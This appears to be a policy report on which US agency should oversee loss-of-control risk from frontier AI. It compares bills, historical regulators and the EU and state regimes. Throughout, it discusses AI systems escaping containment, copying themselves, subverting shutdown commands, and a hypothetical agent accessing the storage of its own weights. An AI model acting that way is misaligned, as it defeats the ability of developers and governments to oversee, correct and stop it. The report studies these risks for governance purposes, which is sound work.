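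### Let the laboratories test and another agency decide

Most of these objections are weaker if the laboratories do the testing and another agency makes the decisions. The TEST AI Act, the 2023 bill that Luján's office was promoting, would have moved toward this arrangement by having NIST and Energy jointly develop places to test AI systems. NIST would have contributed its experience in managing AI risks, and Energy its technical staff.

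The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a related proposal for the June order on frontier models. It objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centers assess the models while government agencies keep the final decision. The centers it names have ties to the Defense Department, but most of the Energy Department's laboratories have the same legal status. One of its arguments assumes that the assessors have no stake in the result, which is less true of Energy's laboratories because of their role in the Genesis Mission.

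Under such a system, a laboratory could test a model's ability to escape and check the developer's containment measures. It would send its findings to a regulator, perhaps the Commerce office in the FRONTIER Act, which could order changes or a pause. The regulator would need a few experts of its own to question the findings, and the power to issue a short-term emergency order before the tests were finished.

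The Energy Secretary would still control much of the laboratories' funding after the split, so they would not be fully independent. Congress could require the laboratories to send their full findings to the Secretary, the regulator and the relevant committees at the same time. The regulator could also give the most important tests to two laboratories, as the weapons program does with its warheads.

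Some of this could begin without a new law. The laboratories often do paid work for other agencies, so CAISI could hire them to test models for self-replication if it had the money and the developers agreed. Only Congress could make the developers take part.

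## Should Congress create a new agency?

A new agency could make loss-of-control risk its main job. It would have no duty to help AI companies sell their products and no AI program of its own to protect. Lawmakers and company leaders have proposed several versions since 2023, and the latest bill would create a cabinet department. The idea has some historical support, mainly because Congress has repeatedly had to take the job of promoting an industry away from the agency that regulates it. But Congress has built most new agencies out of old ones, and since June 2026 it has had little power to stop a president from firing a regulator's leaders.

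### Proposals from 2023 and 2024

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed a new agency in testimony to a Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023. The agency would set safety standards, license AI development above a certain level of capability, and be able to revoke licenses. Independent experts would audit companies' compliance. Altman's example of a test for dangerous abilities was whether a model could copy itself out of its developer's systems, so his proposal clearly covered autonomous behavior. At the same hearing, IBM's Christina Montgomery argued for regulating particular uses of AI instead of creating a new agency.

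Altman's position has changed since then. In May 2025, he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous, and OpenAI's 2026 blueprint would not let CAISI block a model.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a licensing framework in September 2023. techyes' *Sen. Blumenthal hopes to pass AI legislation by year’s end* reported that it would require AI developers to register with an independent oversight agency. The agency could audit applicants, and companies would have to test their models before deployment and report incidents. The one-page framework did not mention autonomous behavior, though its incident reports might have covered an AI's escape. It never became law, and the senators' later Energy Department bill deferred the choice of a permanent regulator.

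Two other bills from that year would have created commissions to regulate large technology platforms. Senator Michael Bennet's commission would have had five members and the power to write rules, investigate companies and fine them. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham wanted one that could license the largest platforms and revoke their licenses. Both bills dealt with problems such as privacy and unfair competition, so an AI agent's escape from a laboratory would have been outside their main purpose. Representative Ted Lieu proposed a temporary commission of 20 experts that would recommend how to regulate AI but have no power over companies. All three bills expired with that Congress.

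The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed in *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) a central authority to license the most advanced models and advise other agencies. The authority could also coordinate the response to an emergency caused by an AI system, a role the other early proposals did not mention. The institute suggested that the authority begin inside the Commerce or Energy Department, to avoid the delays of starting from nothing, and gain more independence later, as CISA did in Homeland Security.

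### A Department of Artificial Intelligence

The most ambitious proposal is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on September 23, 2026. It would ban "artificial superintelligence" and pause the development of advanced AI until a new department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing an advanced model and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

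The bill covers autonomous behavior more directly than the earlier proposals. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the department would monitor frontier systems throughout their lifecycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as "subverting shutdown commands or conducting unauthorized cyberattacks". These powers should cover an internal research model like the main one in the Hugging Face attack.

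The bill's definitions are a serious weakness. The summary's definition of superintelligence includes any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, which today's frontier models arguably do already. The bill also bans systems that show warning signs of superintelligence, including, according to Roll Call, the capacity to deceive humans. Most current chatbots can write a convincing lie if asked. Read literally, the bill might ban products that millions of people use, although Casar said it would not pause all AI systems.

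Individuals who broke the bill's rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that several employees of leading AI companies supported the bill but that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but wanted a more measured approach. Congress had not passed the bill by early December.

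### An "FAA for AI" or a "FINRA for AI"

AI company leaders have proposed two less drastic options, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei proposed an "FAA for AI", a federal agency that, from its first day, could block a model's release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a "FINRA for AI". The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, industry-funded organization that polices stockbrokers under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

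Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* names loss of control as one of four catastrophic risks. The policy would apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. Its proposed power to block models applies to deployment, but Anthropic does not specify whether a new agency should hold that power. Anthropic's ideas for responding to a loss of control include building the capacity to detect escaped systems and shut them down. The company acknowledges that these ideas are less developed than those for biological and cyber risks.

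Under Hassabis's plan, companies would at first share models voluntarily for up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reported that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development if it found a major risk. A coordinated slowdown would be useful because a company may be more willing to stop if its competitors stop too. But competitors who agree to slow down together could face antitrust lawsuits unless Congress protected them.

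The Trump administration considered something similar, a Finra-like watchdog that would vet top AI models. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) carried a Bloomberg story about the plan in July. 杨's Chinese account of the same story, *报道：美国考虑设立独立AI监管机构，对顶级AI模型进行安全审查*, adds that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped draft the plan and that the body would answer to the SEC. It was unclear what the body would test for. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, officials circulated a draft order to create a self-regulatory organization, but the effort stalled.

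The companies then started work on their own version. OpenAI said on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create an AI standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Its planned name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). The White House accord two weeks later kept to self-regulation (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

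A private standards body could hire experts at market salaries and change its rules quickly. But FINRA works because federal law requires most brokers that deal with the public to join, and it can fine them or bar them from the industry. Without a similar law, an AI developer could quit the body as soon as it received an unwelcome finding.

### How Congress created earlier agencies

Congress has often created an agency to deal with the dangers of new technology or products. The table covers four agencies that could be models for AI policy proposals.

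| Agency | Time from technology to statute | Triggering event | First powers | Later repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission (1946) | Almost 8 years from the discovery of nuclear fission, 1 year from the first bomb | The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Government ownership of nuclear material and control of information | Congress allowed private reactors in 1954 and abolished the commission in 1974 |
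| Federal Aviation Agency (1958) | 55 years from the first powered flight | A 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon that killed 128 people | Control of civilian and military air traffic, and safety rules for aircraft and pilots | Congress moved crash investigations to a separate board and removed the duty to promote air travel |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission (1972) | No single technology | A national commission's 1970 report on injuries from household products | Mandatory standards, bans and recalls | Congress favored voluntary standards from 1981, then strengthened the commission in 2008 after recalls of toys containing lead |
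| CISA (2018) | 30 years from the Morris worm, the first major internet attack | No single event, but years of serious hacking | Mostly advice and technical help | Congress added a narrow subpoena power in 2021 and ordered an incident-reporting rule in 2022 |

These times depend heavily on the starting point. Congress passed its first major aviation safety law in 1926, 23 years after the Wright brothers' flight, and put the Commerce Department in charge. The department's aviation bureau ran the navigation system and investigated crashes. In 1935, an airliner crashed in Missouri and killed Senator Bronson Cutting. The bureau blamed the airline, but a Senate committee put part of the blame on the bureau. In 1938, Congress moved aviation oversight to an independent authority. If Commerce becomes the AI regulator, another body should probably investigate its failures.

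All four agencies were built from existing organizations or laws. The Atomic Energy Commission took over the laboratories and factories of the Manhattan Project, and the aviation agency absorbed an older one. The consumer commission inherited laws on flammable fabrics and hazardous household substances from other agencies. CISA was a renamed part of Homeland Security.

This helped them open quickly, and the first three were all operating within seven months of their statutes. Regulating took longer. The consumer commission was more than three years old when it issued its first mandatory standard under the new law, for swimming pool slides, and a court overturned parts of that standard in 1978. The Sanders-Casar pause could therefore last for years if the new department had to finish its rules first. An AI agency that started with CAISI's staff could begin testing models much sooner, but it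 would still need an emergency power it could use before its detailed rules were ready.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

In 1946, Congress put the nuclear program under five civilian commissioners after rejecting a bill that would have given the military a larger role. At first the commission had no private industry to regulate, since the government owned everything important. In 1954, Congress allowed companies to build nuclear power plants, so the commission had to help the new industry grow while also protecting the public from it.

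The conflict appeared almost immediately. In 1956, a group of companies wanted to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, between Detroit and Toledo. The commission's panel of safety experts advised that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run safely there. The commission approved construction anyway and did not publish the panel's report.

One commissioner told Congress about the warning, and labor unions sued to stop the project. The Supreme Court sided with the commission in 1961, partly because the commission would review the reactor's safety again before allowing full operation. In 1966, a loose piece of metal blocked coolant flow and part of the reactor's fuel melted. The accident did not seriously contaminate the area around the plant.

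In 1957, Congress made the Atomic Energy Commission's safety panel permanent and required the commission to publish the panel's reports on individual reactors. The publication rule is a good model for AI because it made the experts' warnings much harder to hide without letting the experts overrule the commission.

Doubts about the commission grew as companies built larger reactors. In 1972 and 1973, it held long hearings on whether emergency cooling systems would work, and some of its own researchers testified that they had doubts. In 1974, Congress split the commission in two. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and a research agency that later became part of the Energy Department took over development. The split was partly about safety, but after the 1973 oil crisis, the White House also wanted an agency that could concentrate on developing new sources of energy.

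The split helped, but it did not immediately change the regulator's habits. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission found that some of the old enthusiasm for promoting nuclear power still influenced the NRC, which had inherited many of its staff from the Atomic Energy Commission. A new AI agency would face the same problem if it hired mostly from AI companies or from offices that promote AI.

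A new agency could also be too cautious. Critics of the NRC argue that an agency will be too cautious if it is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for cheap electricity. The NRC authorized no new reactor construction between the late 1970s and 2012, though high costs and weak demand explain much of that. In 2024, Congress told it to regulate without unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear power. An AI regulator could also consider a model's benefits, as long as it was not responsible for the industry's success.

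### Recombinant DNA

Congress never created an agency for recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s, Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumors in rodents. Other scientists warned that the bacteria might spread, and Berg postponed the experiment.

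In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to pause the riskiest experiments, and scientists generally did. The following February, about 140 of them met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to restart most of the work under strict precautions. They would do riskier experiments in more secure laboratories, using weakened bacteria that could not easily survive outside.

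The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biology, turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory security and banned some experiments. They applied only to institutions that took NIH money for this research, and the main penalty for breaking them was losing that money. Private companies could follow them voluntarily.

Many people thought this was too weak. Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily stopped some experiments at Harvard and MIT, and members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a national commission to regulate the research. Scientists lobbied hard against the bills, and new evidence suggested that the weakened bacteria were much less dangerous than people had feared. No bill passed, and NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978.

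The next problem was organisms intended for release. In 1984, a federal judge blocked a field test of bacteria designed to protect crops from frost, because NIH had not properly studied the environmental effects. The White House responded by publishing the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology in 1986, which divided products among the Food and Drug Administration, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Agriculture Department, mostly under existing laws.

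The results were good overall. The biotechnology industry grew rapidly, and no known laboratory escape of a recombinant organism caused a disaster. But old statutes sometimes fit new products badly. The Food and Drug Administration reviewed a fast-growing salmon as an animal drug and took about 20 years to approve it. A mushroom edited to resist browning needed no Agriculture Department review because it contained no DNA from a plant pest.

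This case is the best historical evidence against creating an AI agency, but its main conditions do not hold for AI. NIH had power over researchers because it funded their work, whereas private investors fund most frontier AI. The biologists paused together, while AI companies have kept competing. The Coordinated Framework worked because existing laws already covered each product, such as a drug or a pesticide, but no existing law covers an AI agent that escapes during a test. Biologists also had good reason within a few years to think the danger was smaller than they had feared, while the incidents of 2026 gave AI researchers reason to worry more.

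### How much can these cases prove?

The four agencies in the table are a biased sample because Congress created all of them. They do not show how often a technology turned out well without an agency, or how many disasters did not lead to one. The recombinant DNA case reduces this bias only a little. A proper comparison would also include technologies such as personal computers and nanotechnology, for which Congress created no dedicated safety regulator.

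It is also hard to know how much an agency achieved. Flying became far safer after 1958, but jet engines, radar and better training would have prevented many crashes anyway.

The comparisons with AI have limits too. Nuclear inspectors can visit a reactor and weigh its uranium, but a company can copy a model's weights in minutes. Aviation regulators learn from thousands of flights a day and the occasional crash, while a severe loss of control might happen only once. Consumer regulators mostly deal with injuries too small to threaten the whole country. CISA is a closer match because it deals with attacks that spread through software, but it never became a regulator of software companies.

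The cases are therefore weak evidence that a new agency would make AI safe, but better evidence about how to design one, because the same problems recurred in different industries. Nuclear power and aviation each had a regulator that also promoted the industry, and Congress changed both arrangements. Both industries also show the value of investigators or experts whose findings the regulator cannot hide.

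### Can a new agency be independent of the president?

Until recently, Congress could protect a regulator by creating a commission whose members the president could fire only "for cause", usually meaning inefficiency, neglect of duty or serious misconduct. The Supreme Court approved this for the FTC in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). Many later agencies relied on that decision, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) explains.

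On June 29, 2026, the Court overruled it 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the president must be able to fire officials who exercise executive power. Executive power includes writing binding rules for private companies, deciding cases against them and suing them in federal court. An AI regulator that could order a shutdown would almost certainly be exercising it too. In 2020, the Court had already reached a similar conclusion about agencies with a single director.

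On the same day, the Court sided with a member of the Federal Reserve Board whom Trump had tried to fire. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Court upheld the board's protection from removal because of the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would not have. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls the ruling narrow and notes that the administration had not let the board member argue her case.

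A new agency would thus be little safer from presidential pressure than an office in the Commerce Department. Even before *Slaughter*, Trump had fired members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission and the NRC. The Sanders-Casar bill would not help, because presidents have long been able to fire cabinet secretaries.

Congress still has other ways to limit a president's influence. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of commissioners to be present before an agency acts, or require more than a simple majority. If both parties had seats, the president's party could not act alone. But these rules could slow the agency or stop it from acting at all. A president could also disable the agency by firing a few members and not replacing them.

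The NRC's emergency rules suggest a way to partly solve the problem of a commission acting too slowly. After Three Mile Island, a 1980 reorganization plan put the chairman in charge of emergencies at nuclear plants, so that the commissioners would not have to agree on each step. An AI commission could similarly let its chair issue a temporary shutdown order and require a bipartisan vote to extend it. The president could still fire the chair for issuing the order, but would have to do so in public.

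Congress could also put the investigators in its own branch instead of the executive branch. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes the *Slaughter* majority as accepting that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". The Government Accountability Office already works this way, and the president cannot fire its head. A similar office for AI could examine serious incidents and report its findings even if the White House wanted them kept quiet. It could not order a company to stop a model, because the Supreme Court held in 1986 that an official Congress can remove may not carry out the laws.

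## Should one agency lead, or several share the work?

Bills in Congress would assign responsibility for loss-of-control risk to four bodies. If more than one passed, a developer might have to report the same AI escape to two agencies with different deadlines and powers.

| Bill | Body chosen | Is loss of control named? | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024, expired) | New office in Commerce | No | Reviewing frontier models for weapons and cyber risks |
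| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Energy Department | Yes, very broadly defined | Barring release by developers that refuse testing |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 version) | New under secretary in Commerce | Yes, but not defined | Suspending a model's development, release or internal use |
| AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | Homeland Security | Yes, and defined | Shutting down a model |
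| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | The sponsors' summary covers models that subvert shutdown commands | Banning some systems and approving others before release |

The three newest proposals would all put a new regulator in the Department of Commerce, Hashim and colleagues reported. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced the SAFE AI Act on November 19. By December 4, the act had a full draft, Senator Adam Schiff had proposed a licensing bill called the MONITOR Act, and Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act.

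Even one lawmaker can support bills that send incident reports to different departments. Representative Nathaniel Moran co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, under which developers would report incidents to Homeland Security. A month earlier, he had introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), under which they would report to the Commerce Secretary.

Congress also has to decide how the chosen body would work with other agencies. A single regulator would receive the reports, judge the evidence and issue the orders itself. A lead agency would be responsible for the result but rely on other agencies for part of the work. Under White House coordination, each agency would keep its own powers, and the president's staff would bring the agencies together and settle disputes.

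### An early warning

Suppose a developer's staff are testing an unreleased model and find that an agent has opened the storage system that holds its own weights. The agent has copied nothing, and nobody knows why it opened it.

Under any of the three arrangements, the warning might not leave the company, because staff could decide it was not worth reporting. A clear legal definition of what must be reported would help, but officials are slow to write such definitions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that "reportable incident" still had no settled definition four years after Congress passed the 2022 law on cyber-incident reporting.

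### A single regulator

The July version of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, comes close to this arrangement. It would treat unauthorized access to a model's weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. The developer would have 72 hours to report it to the new Under Secretary. For the largest developers, the Under Secretary could then order a licensed outside assessor to examine the case. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within another 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the test.

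This route is short, and the public would know whom to blame if it failed. The weakest step is the Under Secretary's review, which the bill requires for every report from a developer but without a deadline. The bill also limits access to people with a specific need to know, so CAISI's experts might not see a report unless someone thought to include them. Even if the report reached the Secretary, one agent's unexplained visit to a storage system might not prove that a catastrophe was imminent.

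The bill does give state attorneys general a partial backup role. They could sign up to receive the incident reports and could sue a developer that broke the reporting rules. They could not stop a test, but they might ask why no federal agency had responded.

The SAFE AI Act would shorten the route further by placing government evaluators inside the companies. An evaluator might see the warning the day it appeared, without waiting for the developer to decide whether it counted as an incident. But according to Hashim and colleagues, most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the Secretary's emergency powers would begin almost immediately.

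### A lead agency with supporting agencies

In its 2026 report on automated AI research, IFP recommends that the White House name Commerce as the government's lead on frontier AI, with CAISI as the hub for expertise and testing. CAISI would supply evaluations to the agencies that manage specific risks: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for biology, the NSA and CISA for cybersecurity, and the Treasury for finance. The NSA would also help AI companies with security.

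Besides CAISI, IFP points to Commerce's chip specialists, export control officials and AI industry analysts. They would be useful in an emergency because they could help the department quickly find out what hardware a model needed and who sold it. But IFP's division of work does not assign loss of control to any agency. CAISI would presumably keep that risk, and a presidential order setting up the system should make this explicit.

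In the storage case, CAISI would receive the warning and share it. An Energy Department laboratory could repeat the test, and the NSA could check whether a foreign spy had hijacked the agent. CISA could warn the cloud company that stored the weights. CAISI would then combine their findings and advise the developer or a senior official.

The warning could stall each time it passed between agencies. The NSA might have an answer it could share only with people with security clearances, or a laboratory might have other work to finish first. CAISI could not order either to hurry, because both belong to other departments. Under IFP's proposal, CAISI would also mainly give advice, so someone else would have to decide whether to stop the test.

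The government has tried sharing some of the work. In November 2024, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce and became its chair. The other founding members came from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security (including CISA), and the National Institutes of Health. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a plan for members to share experts and equipment, develop tests and assess risks jointly. By May 2026, more than 10 agencies were taking part.

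That growth, under two presidents with very different AI policies, is good evidence that agencies will pool their expertise when a technical body asks them to. But TRAINS was set up to test models, not to handle emergencies. Its listed subjects include nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks but not loss of control, and its announcement included no procedure for handling urgent findings. The taskforce also carried out Biden's 2024 national security memorandum, which Trump rescinded in June 2026. Agencies can still cooperate voluntarily, but that memorandum no longer requires them to.

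### Coordination from the White House

The current system is closest to one in which several agencies share the work. Gold reported in August that the Office of the National Cyber Director, Commerce, the Treasury and the Pentagon all help oversee AI. Administration officials told Gold that this was the right approach for a technology that affects so many industries. But Gold found little agreement within the executive branch on who was ultimately responsible.

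A developer with a worrying test result would therefore probably call the official it knew best. That official would have to recognize the danger and tell the White House. White House staff would then have to invite the right people to a meeting, but this summer CAISI would not have been allowed to attend.

The warning could stall at any of those steps without anyone breaking a rule. Even after a quick meeting, the president would need an agency with the legal power to act. Export controls might not cover an unreleased model used only by American staff.

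The White House can settle conflicts that no single department can. If the military depended on a suspect model, for instance, the president could weigh the danger of leaving it on against the danger of turning it off. The White House can also move faster than an agency writing a formal rule. Its Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, Hashim and colleagues reported.

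The president's staff do not always control what departments do. Early this year, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but the White House still worked closely with the company during the litigation that followed. According to Gold, a federal court ruled in August that the Pentagon had to remove the label, though a related case was still pending.

### A committee with a statute and deadlines

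The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) shows how Congress could make shared work more reliable. CFIUS checks whether foreign purchases of American businesses threaten national security. President Ford created it by executive order in 1975, and Congress wrote it into law in 2007. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and its members include the Departments of Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security.

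For each case, the Treasury can name another member with relevant expertise to help lead the work. The Director of National Intelligence analyzes the threat. The committee has 45 days for a first review and usually up to 45 more for an investigation. It can suspend a deal in the meantime and can approve one with conditions. The president, who alone can block a deal permanently, must decide within 15 days after the investigation ends.

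Nippon Steel's bid for U.S. Steel showed that the deadlines can force a decision when the committee is divided, but can't ensure that the decision lasts. In December 2024, the committee's members could not agree, so the case went to President Biden, who blocked the purchase in January. Trump allowed a revised version that June. The companies had also been able to delay the decision by withdrawing their application and filing it again a few months before the case went to Biden, which restarted the clock.

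CFIUS also gives companies a reason to report voluntarily. Most foreign buyers do not have to notify it of a deal, but many do because it can force a sale years later if the deal was never reviewed. In 2019, it told a Chinese company to sell Grindr, a dating app the company had bought without asking for a review. AI developers have no similar reason to disclose bad news, so an AI committee would need reporting to be mandatory.

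The process would also need to work in hours instead of weeks. The lead agency might have 24 hours to assess a serious report, and the developer would have to pause the test during that time. If the agencies disagreed or missed the deadline, the case would go automatically to a named White House official. A busy laboratory or an absent official could still delay the answer, but the warning would not be dropped.

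### The case for sector expertise

*Safeguarding AI Is Up to Everyone*, a Scientific American editorial published while Lina Khan led the FTC, argues that no single agency should lead on AI as a whole because the technology is too varied. Chatbots, drug discovery and self-driving cars involve different dangers. The editorial recommends that all agencies quickly agree on common rules and that each add its own for the industries it knows.

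This is a good argument when companies have already deployed the AI. The Food and Drug Administration knows far more than CAISI about what makes a medical device safe. But the agent in the storage case is not yet treating patients or driving passengers. Because it belongs to no sector, a system built only on sector regulators would leave no agency responsible for handling the warning.

Sector agencies would be essential if the government had to shut down a model already in use. Health officials could find out which hospitals relied on it, and energy officials could find out which power companies did. These agencies would be most useful in a supporting role, with a duty to keep that information up to date before an emergency.

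### Europe, California and New York

Three governments other than the US federal government have each named a body to oversee frontier AI developers. The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest powers.

| | EU AI Office | California Office of Emergency Services | New York office in the Department of Financial Services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | One of four main risks in the code of practice | Reportable if it kills or injures someone | Reportable, on terms close to California's |
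| What developers must send | Safety documents and serious-incident reports | Incident reports, usually within 15 days, and regular summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports within 72 hours, and registration details |
| What it may demand | More information, and access to a model for its own tests | Nothing further | More information, by writing new rules |
| What it may do | Require fixes, or take a model off the EU market | Review the reports and publish an annual summary | Write rules and publish annual reports |
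| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, sought in court by the attorney general | $3 million for repeat violations, sought in court by the attorney general |

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. It describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act binds every company that offers a covered model in Europe. The European Commission can therefore demand records from American developers that CAISI can only request. The Commission couldn't fine them until August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how firmly it will act.

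The EU arrangement shares some weaknesses with the American proposals. The Commission both promotes and regulates Europe's AI industry. The Act also excludes models used only for research before they reach the market, so OpenAI might have argued that the main model in the July attack was exempt.

California's office was a sensible choice to receive urgent reports, because it already coordinates the response to earthquakes and wildfires. But receiving reports is mostly all it can do. It cannot inspect a developer or stop a test, and the state's narrow definition of a reportable incident would probably leave out the agent in the storage system.

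A New York law gives the work to the state's financial regulator, which is used to supervising powerful companies. The regulator's office can add reporting requirements as the technology changes, without waiting for lawmakers. The law does not take effect until January 1, 2027, so the office has no track record yet.

Congress could end or limit these state efforts. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

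The July version of the FRONTIER Act bars "new" state requirements, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the existing California and New York laws, and a similar one in Illinois, as targets of the clause. Trahan's revised bill and the SAFE AI and MONITOR bills would leave stronger state laws in place.

Keeping the state offices would give a warning another route if the federal one stalled. But developers would have to file duplicate paperwork during an emergency, when their staff need to focus on the response. California's law already addresses this by allowing the state's emergency office to let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead, if that rule is at least roughly as strict.

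## Should Congress assign the job before a catastrophe?

The incidents of 2026 are enough reason for Congress to name a lead agency for loss-of-control risk now, and to make developers report escapes, without waiting for researchers to understand the danger better. The evidence is much weaker for powers that could hold back the whole industry, such as licensing.

### The case for acting now

Agencies take years to carry out new duties, as CISA's overdue rule on cyber-incident reporting shows. The government may not have that long. According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI will fully automate AI research by 2028. An agency created in late 2027 might still be hiring its first experts when that happened.

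The timing is uncertain, and AI companies have a commercial interest in making impressive forecasts. IFP also cites a simple METR forecast that AI will be able to do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, and notes that Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent speedup in AI progress as of August 2026. Even 2032 would leave an agency little time to recruit staff, write rules and defend them in court.

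Waiting is also risky because the first severe event may be irreversible. After a plane crash, officials can ground similar planes while investigators find the fault. But if copies of an AI system were running on computers nobody could find, officials might have no way to stop them, even if Congress then passed a better law.

Laws written in a crisis are often poor. After recalls of toys containing lead, Congress passed limits on lead in 2008 that also covered ordinary children's books and youth motorbikes, and it had to loosen them in 2011. IFP worries that a serious AI incident could lead to a similar law, such as a broad ban on new data centers. That would slow AI research, but it would also reduce the computing power available for other problems.

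Many people in the AI industry want the government to prepare. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Gold reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI supported the letter. IFP points out that the letter doesn't specifically justify its claims, so it is good evidence that insiders are worried but weaker evidence that their concerns are correct.

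### The case for waiting

In 2024, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, reviewed 28 common concerns about AI in *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns*. It listed "superintelligent" AI among the concerns that called for policies other than regulation, such as research funding or support for industry standards. That position was reasonable when the danger was mostly theoretical, but it predates the break-ins of 2026.

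The best-known current skeptics are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University who describe AI as a "normal technology" and expect its effects to unfold over decades. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan sums up the world's readiness for catastrophic risks as "we have work to do but we're on track".

The two set out their latest position in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They prefer resilience, which means making society better at withstanding and recovering from harm. For example, the government could help schools, hospitals and power companies find weaknesses in their own networks. That would protect them whichever company's model an attacker used. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) also argues for resilience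 because damaging AI incidents may become a permanent part of life.

Early rules can target the wrong thing. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of encryption, which the US government once restricted because it feared criminals would use it. Courts and later officials rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The 2024 Senate bill on AI is a similar example, since it covered weapons and cyber risks but not loss of control.

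A regulator may also come to serve the companies it oversees, or a president may misuse it. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that modest controls could gradually lead to a government that decides which AI research people may publish. They call the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk an early sign. IFP wants action now but also worries about misuse.

The last major argument against acting early is that rivals may gain from it. Gold reported that Washington has been wary of setting rules in large part because it fears falling behind China, and that some officials defend the current approach as flexible. A LessWrong post, *AI is not normal technology*, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI but says their policy conclusions may be correct. It argues that the United States must not slow its defenses while its adversaries improve their attacks.

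These arguments are much stronger against some policies than others. A six-month ban on training new models might give China a meaningful lead, but requiring incident reports would not, because each report takes a company's staff a few hours or days.

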